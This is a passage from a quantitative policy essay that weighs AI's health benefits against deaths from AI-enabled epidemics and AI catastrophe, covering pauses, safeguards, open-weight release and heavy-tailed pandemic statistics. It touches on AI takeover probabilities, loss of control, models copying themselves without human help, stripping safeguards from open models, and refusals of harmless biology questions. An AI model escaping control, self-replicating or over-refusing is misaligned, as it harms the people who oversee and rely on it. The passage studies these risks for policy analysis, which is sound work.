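The break-even level of 0.15% a year is about 12 million deaths. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year is about a thousandth of that. If the mean of his simulated results is nearer 50,000, the fraction is still only about one in 250.

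This comparison makes AI look better than it should, because Clancy counts the benefits of all science, and frontier AI supplies only some of them. His break-even level falls roughly in proportion to the benefits. If a year of AI progress is worth a tenth as much as a year of science, the level is 1.2 million deaths a year, and if it is worth a hundredth as much, about 120,000. Twelve thousand deaths a year would cancel the benefits of AI only if those benefits were as small as a thousandth of those of science.

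A year of AI progress could also be worth more than a year of science if AI systems can do years of research in months. The benefits might then reach the average person in less than the 74 years Clancy allows. But these systems might also bring the dangers forward by more than a year.

### The same panel on both sides

The LEAP experts forecast harms and benefits under the same two scenarios. An expert who overestimates what AI can do will probably overestimate both, so some of the error should cancel out. The table shows the difference between rapid and slow AI progress up to 2050. For epidemics, it instead takes the added risk from the 2025 biosecurity survey and the death toll from Righetti.

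| Effect up to 2050 | Calculation | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Saved from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | Gain grows evenly from zero in 2026 to 1.15 million a year | 14 million |
| Lost to AI-enabled epidemics | 1.2 points a year × 2.5 million deaths × 24 years | 720,000 |
| Lost to all AI-related catastrophes | 4 points × at least 820 million deaths | At least 33 million |

Rapid progress saves about 19 lives for every life lost if the sum counts only epidemics as misuse, but it causes more than two deaths for every life saved if the sum includes every kind of AI catastrophe. Two people can therefore accept all the figures in the table and reach opposite conclusions, because one is thinking of bioterrorism and the other of AI catastrophe in general. People who argue publicly about whether AI is "worth the risk" often don't say which they mean.

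The conclusion on epidemics is favourable by a wide margin. At an added risk of 1.2 points a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 48 million people to reverse it. But the conclusion depends on a bottom-up estimate of misuse. If misuse accounted for more than about 42% of LEAP's 4 points, it alone would kill more people than the three diseases.

The unfavourable verdict is much less secure, mainly because the table leaves out most of the benefits. Saving another 19 million lives by 2050, or about 800,000 a year, would close the gap. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so AI could do this by preventing a little over 1% of deaths from other causes. Higher incomes might also close the gap. At the World Health Organization's average value per death, 800,000 lives a year are worth 3 trillion international dollars, less than 2% of world output.

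Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the expected toll too low. The 33 million is a minimum, since a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. It is also based on a median forecast, although an expected toll should be based on the mean. If a tenth of the panel thought rapid progress would add 40 points of risk and everyone else said 4, the average would be 7.6 points and the expected toll 62 million. The differences between the scenarios, in both harms and benefits, also don't measure what rapid progress itself causes.

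### How much harm a pause removes

Governments can't choose LEAP's slow scenario. They can order a pause, require safeguards, do both or do neither. For each policy the sum is:

Net lives saved = (share of the added harm removed × added harm) − lives lost because benefits arrive late or never

If a one-year pause delayed all the gains against the three diseases by a year, about 1.1 million more people would die by 2050. The table shows the net result for different shares of the harm the pause might prevent, using the 33 million figure for all catastrophes and the 720,000 figure for epidemics.

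| Share of added harm removed | Net lives, all AI catastrophes | Net lives, epidemics only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.8 million | −1.1 million |
| 4% | +0.2 million | −1.1 million |
| 10% | +2.2 million | −1.1 million |
| 50% | +15 million | −0.8 million |
| 100% | +32 million | −0.4 million |

If epidemics are the only concern, the pause fails even if it prevents every one of them, but if all AI catastrophes count, it needs to remove only about 3.4% of the harm. A five-year pause would lose 5.2 million lives and have to remove 16% of the harm, and a permanent halt would lose all 14 million and have to remove 42%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, says a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough, and asks world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits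 of pauses of different lengths.

These estimates of the benefits lost to a pause are probably too high, because some of the gain does not depend on better models. If half of the gain would still happen during a pause, the required shares halve as well.

The share of the risk that a pause removes depends on where the risk comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources. State hazard is the danger of having models of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building up.

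Gan applies this to loss of control, but it matters at least as much for misuse, which is mostly a state hazard because attackers can use existing models. AI has already met the survey's condition, so if the estimate of 1.2 points is right, much of that risk is here now, and a pause could only stop it from growing.

It might not even do that, because attackers can turn to open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models' lead over open ones at around four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lead of four to five months on a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If only the leading closed developers paused for a year, and open-weight developers kept up their pace, open models would catch up within about five months and then move ahead. Defenders would lose the head start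 they now get from closed models. A pause meant to reduce misuse therefore has to cover open-weight developers in every country that has them.

A pause could remove a much larger share of the risk from loss of control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which removes almost half the risk. But the 40% is an input to the model, chosen to set how productive safety research is. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the highest probability the paper considers. It applies to a scenario in which AI goes at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts.

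Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. What a laboratory learns from safety research during a pause can protect every later model, but if it only serves customers and does no safety research, it faces the same dangers when it resumes. Gan's laboratory also benefits because its computing power quadruples in a year. After a year's pause, it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put some of the rest into safety.

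In one of Gan's cases, a policy of this kind lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These results also rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. They show that a pause could remove most of the risk of losing control if safety research works well, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Safeguards in the same formula

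Respondents to the biosecurity survey expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added epidemic risk, which would prevent about 650,000 of the 720,000 deaths. To cancel this out, safeguards would have to reduce the gain against the three diseases by almost 5%, whereas a one-year pause would reduce it by 8%.

Some safeguards slow down legitimate researchers, because models that refuse dangerous biology questions also refuse some harmless ones. Other safeguards have very minor drawbacks. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin (2026) that the centre had analysed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and found it worthwhile even if only the UK adopted it.

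The nine-tenths figure is optimistic because it assumes closed weights for the most advanced models. In SecureBio's tests, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data. Moulange says undoing this now takes hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, but expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years. Even if safeguards removed only half the epidemic risk, they would save 360,000 lives, and a pause would still do worse on epidemics alone.

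Counting all AI catastrophes changes the ranking. Suppose safeguards are free, save 650,000 lives from epidemics and do nothing about loss of control. A one-year pause is then better than safeguards if it prevents more than about 5.4% of the 33 million deaths. Governments could do both. But once safeguards have removed nine-tenths of the epidemic risk, a pause can prevent at most another 72,000 epidemic deaths, so the case for a pause must depend almost entirely on other dangers.

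### Greenblatt on open-weight models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a single decision, whether to release open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

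He reasons that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent terrorists there are. The estimate is about eight times Righetti's headline figure but only twice the probable mean of Righetti's simulations. One commenter calculated that it would add about 4% to the average toll of epidemics since 1900, which is about 2.4 million deaths a year when scaled to today's population.

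At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt calculates that open release would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% to justify that on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. That is demanding because only the value added by openness counts, and most of the model's economic value would exist anyway, since people could use it through its developer's website. He doubts that openness adds that much.

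Yet he thinks release probably does more good than harm. Outside researchers can retrain open models and study their inner workings, which helps them learn to keep later systems under control. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of deaths from release.

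The argument depends on how large the later danger is. If the expected toll is LEAP's 33 million deaths rather than 1.6 billion, open models would have to reduce it by one part in 330 for each year of release, which is much harder to believe. The argument also depends on openness reducing the risk at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models, much of the benefit of release would disappear.

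He does not campaign for release, because it would be "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He does not campaign against it either, because he thinks people who worry most about takeover would be wrong to call release harmful overall, and that a fight with the many supporters of open models would use up political influence they need elsewhere. But he wants companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers. He also wants them to filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to support better DNA screening.

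His conclusion depends on how capable the models are. He expects open release to become harmful once models make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks it probably also becomes harmful once they greatly speed up research on new biological weapons. Open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so his verdict on the models of 2025 may already be out of date.

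The blogger Scott Alexander also stays neutral, but for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would frighten governments into banning open models before a large one could happen.

He concedes that attacks may be too rare to provide this warning in time. Righetti's model supports the concern, since it predicts only one attempt to start an epidemic every 18 years, even if attackers have AI help. Alexander expects AI-enabled hacking to alarm governments sooner. He may be right, but a ban would not remove copies people had already downloaded, so the warning would have to come before anyone released an AI model capable of the large attack.

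### Whether faster AI makes pandemics less likely

The formula treats AI's effect on pandemics as a harm. Some people expect it to be a benefit in the long run, because AI could help build defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says the abilities that help attackers also hold "extraordinary promise for defense". AI can spot unusual patterns of disease in scattered health records, speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and help establish whether an outbreak was deliberate.

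If AI will eventually end the danger, a pause prolongs it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligent AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to other risks, both natural and man-made. On Clancy's reading of the 2022 tournament, each extra year in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses would cause 170,000 deaths by the superforecasters' estimates and 3.1 million by the experts'. The higher figure is almost three times the number of deaths from the three diseases that a one-year pause would cause.

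In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Dickens (2026) rejects the argument for speed. He believes that nobody today knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and that people would probably learn how within a century without AI. If AI packs a century of science into a decade, they could have that knowledge by 2036. Safeguards on the models would not prevent this, because an attacker could use the published science without AI help.

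Dickens argues that only an AI with near-total control over what people do could then remove the danger. To keep the dangerous period short, humanity would have to move quickly from AI that speeds up biology to AI with that much control. Moving quickly would lower the risk of pandemics but raise the risk of AI takeover, because it would leave little time to make sure that the controlling AI is safe.

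Commenters replied that Dickens accounts for AI speeding up dangerous biology but not the work of managing it. One noted that in cybersecurity, developers can use a new model to fix software before attackers get access to the model. Dickens considers the balance between attack and defence irrelevant to his point, because the ability to cause extinction would still rise from zero. He is right about the ability, but the risk also depends on whether the release of a pathogen would succeed. If buildings had air clean enough to stop most infections, many more people could know how to make a dangerous virus without the risk rising much.

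The central question in the dispute is whether defences would speed up as much as discoveries. Suppose that, at today's pace, it would take 50 years to get from the first extinction-level pathogens to reliable defences, with a 0.1% risk of disaster each year. The total risk would then be about 5%. The table shows what happens if AI makes research ten times as fast.

| Effect of AI | Years in danger | Yearly risk | Total risk |
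|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Defences ten times as fast, yearly risk unchanged | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Defences and dangerous discoveries both ten times as fast | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Dangerous discoveries ten times as fast, defences twice as fast | 25 | 1% | 22% |

The last row seems closest to the near future. AI can design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of patients, and fitting buildings with better ventilation takes years. An attacker also has to do physical work, but needs to succeed only once. Governments can move faster after a shock. Clancy shows that funding for the main US infectious-disease research institute rose sharply in response to AIDS and again when officials feared bioterrorism. But funding after an attack would come too late if the pathogen killed everyone.

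Dickens's argument is therefore persuasive against speeding up AI in general to prevent pandemics, but weaker against using AI specifically for defence, as another commenter proposed. Moulange favours this approach and wants defenders to get new models before the public does. He would use AI to search wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens and to trace engineered ones to their makers. He also points to vaccines against whole families of viruses, several of which are already in the later stages of trials. Governments could pay for much of this work during a pause, using existing models. The pause would then hurt biological defence only where progress required a more capable model.

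## How heavy-tailed harms change the expected value

Most of the epidemic calculations so far use Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths. The true average could be far higher or lower, because it depends on how often an epidemic is much worse than the typical one.

### Heavy tails and exponents

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme outcomes account for much or most of the average. With wealth, for example, if someone with $1 billion joins 999 people who each own $100,000, the average rises to about $1.1 million. Height isn't heavy-tailed, since even the tallest person alive would barely change the average height of 1,000 people.

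Many heavy tails are roughly power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Among epidemics that kill more than *u* people, the share that kill more than *x* is (*u*/*x*)^α, where α is the exponent. With a threshold of 100,000 deaths and an exponent of 1, one in ten of these epidemics kills more than a million people, and one in 100 kills more than ten million. Epidemics with 10 to 100 million deaths are ten times rarer than those with one to ten million and ten times as deadly, so both groups add the same amount to the average death toll.

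With an exponent of 2, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic 100 times rarer, so the largest ones add little to the average death toll. If the exponent is 0.5, the same increase makes an epidemic only about three times rarer, and the largest ones account for most of the average. At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of an event, as the world's population does for deaths.

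### One survey answer, three death tolls

The 2025 biosecurity survey gave an added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Suppose the death tolls of these epidemics follow a power law that stops at 8.2 billion, the number of people alive. The expected number of deaths a year is then:

p × u × α/(α − 1) × [1 − (u/H)^(α − 1)] / [1 − (u/H)^α]

Here p is 0.012, u is 100,000 and H is 8.2 billion. If α is 1, the formula becomes p × u × ln(H/u) / (1 − u/H).

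| Exponent | Median deaths per epidemic | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Share from epidemics that kill over a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140,000 | 200,000 | 2,400 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 13,600 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 29 million | 344,000 | 69% |

The survey answer is compatible with all three results, even though the highest is more than 140 times the lowest. The median epidemics differ by less than a factor of three, so seeing a few ordinary ones would hardly help anyone choose between the rows. With an exponent of 0.5, epidemics that kill over a tenth of humanity happen about once in 11,000 years but cause more than two-thirds of the expected deaths.

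Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85. In the earlier comparison with tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, the lives saved exceed the expected deaths unless the average epidemic kills at least about 48 million people, which would take an exponent of about 0.43. The lives saved are therefore greater in every row of the table, but with an exponent of 0.5, expected deaths from epidemics offset more than half of them.

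The estimate also depends on how the power law is cut off. The formula excludes epidemics with death tolls above the world's population and spreads their probability over smaller ones. If those epidemics are instead counted as killing everyone, expected deaths per year roughly double, from 344,000 to about 686,000, and the yearly chance of extinction is about one in 24,000.

Asking experts may not narrow the range of severity estimates much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that nine cybersecurity experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the damage from an attack, than about probabilities.

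### The record of past epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, almost two-fifths of the total.

They estimated an exponent of about 0.62 from the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Using the world's population as an upper limit on deaths, they calculated that epidemics of this size kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. Their average is higher because it allows for epidemics worse than any so far.

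In the worked example, an exponent of 0.62 gives about 145,000 expected deaths a year, and using the average of 20.1 million directly gives about 240,000. But the range within two standard errors of that exponent runs from about 0.4, which gives roughly 850,000 expected deaths a year, to about 1.7, which gives roughly 3,000.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and found an exponent of 0.71. This exponent describes intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so it does not measure the same quantity as the earlier estimate. An epidemic that kills ten million people in one year is ten times as intense as one that kills ten million over a decade. They also allowed the rate of new epidemics to change over time. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, they expect an epidemic as intense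 as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years.

Both studies put the exponent below 1. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and doubts that the deaths follow a power law. A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fits them equally well. A true power law should also give a stable exponent, but Corral found that it rises with the minimum death toll used in the fit, from 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds.

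This dispute matters less for expected deaths than it seems to. If Corral's log-normal distribution stops at 8.2 billion deaths, the average epidemic above 100,000 deaths kills roughly 25 million people, and the worked example gives about 300,000 deaths a year. That is close to the bottom row of the table, even though the distribution is not a power law. Corral also warns that the risks from a log-normal tail can be enormous.

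Gaps in the record are a better reason for doubt. Cirillo and Taleb's list includes only the Black Death for the years between 735 and 1485. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people and are missing from the list. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* draws on 5,338 Chinese records, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty, and notes that better record-keeping may explain part of the rise after 1400.

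If chroniclers recorded the worst epidemics but missed many moderate ones, the true exponent is higher than estimated and the average toll is lower. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by changing each death toll by up to 20% and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at a time, but Corral points out that resampling a biased list does not remove the bias.

### From natural epidemics to deliberate ones

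Even a complete record would mostly describe natural epidemics from before modern medicine. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, along with everything after 1945. Corral thinks statistics from earlier centuries have limited use today because people should now be better at containing a disease, which would make the historical tail too heavy for estimating today's risk.

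Epidemics can grow exponentially, which is a reason to expect heavy-tailed death tolls whatever caused the outbreak. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's death toll can be heavy-tailed even if its growth rate is not. If deaths grow 1,000-fold over some period, doubling the growth rate would make them grow a millionfold, so moderate uncertainty about the rate becomes enormous uncertainty about the toll.

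Corral describes another mechanism that can produce heavy tails. An outbreak dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and it can grow rapidly if each infects more. Once it is large, people react and push that average back towards one. In a simple model where the average is exactly one, the distribution of epidemic sizes has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5. Corral calls this picture highly idealised. Neither his argument nor Taleb's depends on how the first person caught the disease.

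Deliberate epidemics differ from natural ones because somebody chooses the pathogen. Lone attackers who can only copy a known virus may cause epidemics of a familiar size, and many people may already have some immunity. If AI helped them find a more dangerous virus, past epidemics would be a poorer guide to the harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt suggests that an early attack that gets a lot of media attention might inspire others, as seems to happen with mass shootings in the United States. Attacks would then come in clusters, and the worst years could do much more harm than any single attack.

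Forecasts from the 2022 tournament provide a rough check on the exponent. On Clancy's reading, the superforecasters expected an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity to kill about 5% on average, and the experts expected 8%. Power laws with exponents of about 0.9 and 0.65, respectively, would give the same averages. This evidence is weak because Clancy had to assume a typical death toll within each range. Still, together with the historical estimates, it makes an exponent between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable choice. Expected deaths could then be anywhere from about 14,000 to 344,000 a year.

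### The dismal theorem

Heavy tails can cause even more trouble when analysts convert losses into a measure of welfare. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a "dismal theorem" that he thought could upend standard cost–benefit analysis. He assumed that people have to estimate how widely outcomes vary using limited data, that they know of no limit to the possible loss, and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer.

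Limited data make the tail heavier. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has very thin tails, but its width is unknown. Averaging over the widths that fit the data gives a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. More data raise the exponent, which thins the tails, but they remain power-law for any finite amount of data.

When harms are heavy-tailed, the value of an extra dollar can rise faster than the probability of disaster falls. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), halving people's income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. If the probability of a disaster falls with the sixth power of the number of times it halves income, a disaster with 20 halvings is 64 times less likely than one with ten, but an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much after it. Going from 20 halvings to 40 makes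 the disaster another 64 times less likely and the dollar about a trillion times as valuable. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and people should be willing to give up almost anything today to secure one.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of income, below which people die, and linked it to a value for civilisation analogous to the value of a statistical life. In his theorem, the expected value of a future dollar grows without limit as this value increases.

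Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold in many uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a simpler model to show that a heavy tail produces an infinite expected loss only if the coefficient of risk aversion is greater than one plus the exponent of the tail. He estimated an exponent of about 4.2 from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, or about 2.4 for the very worst, so a coefficient of 2 is too low to make the expected loss infinite. However, most of those countries could still trade with a functioning outside world, which makes them a poor guide to a disaster that affects everyone.

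Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that the worst outcome would be an infinite loss. It implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. In practice, people accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that his main idea does not depend on the exact mathematics. Even if physics limits how far temperatures can rise, economists still have to assume how bad the most extreme warming would be, and small changes in that assumption can greatly change the recommended policy. His argument seems right, and it applies to pandemics too.

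### Valuing the cap

An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so its expected death toll is always finite. Nordhaus would call this weak tail dominance, where rare events strongly affect the expected value, but it converges as the analyst includes ever rarer ones. The expected value still depends on how much worse extinction is than other disasters.

In Weitzman's model, people facing a probability q of extinction value a small reduction in that probability as if survival were worth λ times their income. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their income to remove the risk. Weitzman takes 100 for λ from studies of the value of a statistical life, and uses 1,000 to illustrate a higher value for civilisation as a whole. The table applies both values of λ to his example and to the yearly extinction risks that Clancy derived from the tournament.

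| Chance of extinction | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (Weitzman's example) | 33% of income | 83% |
| 1 in 4,375 (tournament experts) | 2.2% | 19% |
| 1 in 625,000 (superforecasters) | 0.016% | 0.16% |

Anyone who finds 19% absurd has to reject either the experts' probability or the λ of 1,000, and nothing in the formula indicates which is wrong. Under the formula, though, a heavy tail does not automatically justify unlimited sacrifice. With the superforecasters' probability, even a λ of 10,000 would justify giving up only 1.6% of income.

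Nordhaus adds that a tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroid impacts, they make no difference to the choice between policies. The same is true of any extreme risk that a pause in AI development would come too late to prevent.

### Tails among the benefits

Heavy tails do not always favour caution, because benefits can have them too. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and how the tail risks of climate change compare with those of remedies such as nuclear power.

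AI's benefits could include explosive growth. Suppose an economy will grow by 5% a year but has a 1% chance of growing by 30% instead. After 20 years it would be 2.7 times its original size at 5% growth and 190 times at 30%, so the 1% chance raises expected income by about 70%. But extra income matters less to people who are already rich. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the 1% chance is worth only as much as a guaranteed 4% rise in income. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it is worth as much as a guaranteed rise of about 1%. At that level of risk aversion, even unlimited wealth would be worth no more than avoiding the loss of half one's income.

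Saving lives does not lose value in this way. About 60 million people die each year, so a 1% chance that AI halves that number would save an expected 300,000 lives a year. That is almost as many as the 344,000 expected deaths from epidemics with an exponent of 0.5, although the people saved might gain only a few years each.

Heavy tails also make defending against natural epidemics more valuable. At today's population, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would kill about 47 million people a year. If one occurs every 400 years and lasts at least a year, such epidemics kill an average of at least 117,000 people a year. AI that prevented a tenth of these deaths would roughly offset Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 added deaths. Marani and colleagues calculate that such epidemics would occur every 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider plausible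 within decades. That would roughly triple the value of the same defence.

We have better evidence for extreme harms than for extreme benefits. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, so we know a disease can do this, at least without modern medicine. No large economy has grown by 30% a year for 20 years, and no invention has suddenly halved the world's deaths. But nobody has observed an AI-enabled epidemic either, so using the deadliest past epidemics to estimate the harm from one is still an extrapolation.

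The harms are also harder to reverse than a pause. Governments can end a pause, though too late for people who died in the meantime. Extinction is permanent and would prevent all later benefits. Weitzman notes that climate policy can involve irreversible losses on both sides, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere and money spent on unnecessary clean technology can't be recovered. A permanent halt to AI would also permanently give up the best outcomes, so the argument from irreversibility supports a temporary pause much better than a permanent halt.

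A delay is more useful if people learn something from it. Waiting alone would reveal almost nothing about events this rare, but research on the potential severity of an engineered epidemic could reduce the uncertainty much sooner, and work on defences that limit its spread could reduce the harm.

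## Present lives, future generations and the value of extra income

Two people can agree on every probability in a forecast and still disagree about whether to slow AI down. Suppose both think a pause would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point but delay new medicines by ten years. One may oppose the pause because they count only people alive today, while the other supports it because they also count everyone who would be born if humanity survived. They may also disagree about how much extra income benefits people who are already well off.

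Most of these arguments were about AI takeover or extinction, so they apply to misuse only to the extent that an attack could end civilisation. Clancy's reading of the 2022 tournament implies a yearly chance of between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 4,375 that an engineered pandemic causes extinction, which is far below most of the risks discussed here.

### 680 million deaths

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a simple estimate that counts only people now alive. He assumes a 2% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause in AI development would halve that risk. He also assumes that AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of the roughly 68 million people who would die each year during the pause. On these assumptions, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. It would prevent about 82 million expected deaths by lowering the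 chance of losing everyone by one percentage point. Even a two-year pause with the same effect on the risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

His opponent in the debate accepted that a pause does existing people more harm than good unless it cuts the risk by about one percentage point per year, but expected a larger cut.

Barnett's conclusion holds if AI prevents more than about 12% of deaths, or 8 million a year. But the LEAP experts forecast only 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050, which is less than 2% of all deaths. Delaying a gain of that size by ten years would lead to 11.5 million more deaths, and the pause would clearly be the better choice. The same experts expect Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, so they evidently think people will still die of old age.

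Even if a cure needs ten years of trials, a ten-year pause still delays it by ten years, and people die in the meantime. Slow drug trials are therefore a weaker objection than they seem. How long the survivors would live matters more. If the average person has 40 years left, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life. The 680 million deaths are a larger loss only if the people saved would have lived an average of at least about five more years. Many very old patients cured of one disease would soon die of another, unless AI also slowed ageing, as Barnett expects.

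If misuse is the only danger, the pause looks worse. The tournament experts' figure comes to a 0.23% chance of extinction over ten years, or 19 million expected deaths. Even a pause that removed all of that risk would be expected to lose more lives than it saved if it delayed medical advances that would save more than 1.9 million lives a year.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) develops the same line of thought in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to heart surgery that could kill the patient but could also give them many healthy years. A patient who refuses the surgery faces a small risk every day, and the risk adds up. Bostrom argues that humanity is now in the position of the patient who refuses, because disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day.

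In his basic model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

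This holds for any risk below 97%. That limit depends on the figure of 1,400 years. The limit would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years, and to 20% if it added ten.

The comparison with an operation doesn't fit misuse very well, because attackers would still be there afterwards. The tournament experts' forecasts imply that each person has a 0.046% chance per year of dying in an engineered pandemic. If that risk continued after the launch, life expectancy would be about 850 years instead of 1,400, but the limit would fall only to 95%.

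Waiting can be better than launching at once if safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ (one in 40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (one in 1,400) after it. The delay that gives existing people the most years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, they should launch immediately. Otherwise they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk. The table applies the formula to several cases. The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45% after a year.

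| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace. Fast research is soon complete, and when research is very slow, more people die during the wait than it saves.

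In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longer if future years are discounted by 3%, or if people value a thousandth year of life less than a fiftieth. It is shorter if life would be twice as good after the launch. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can study it before release. The best plan is then often to move quickly until that point and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails.

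Misuse is one of his reasons for keeping that pause short. AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons while developers held back a stronger system that could counter those weapons. He also doubts that the weaker AI would reduce death rates quickly. The misuse argument assumes that the stronger system would defend people well and that safeguards on the weaker ones would not be enough.

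The best launch date also varies from person to person. A typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, so a 20-year delay would do him little harm, while most 80-year-olds would die before the launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, since sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

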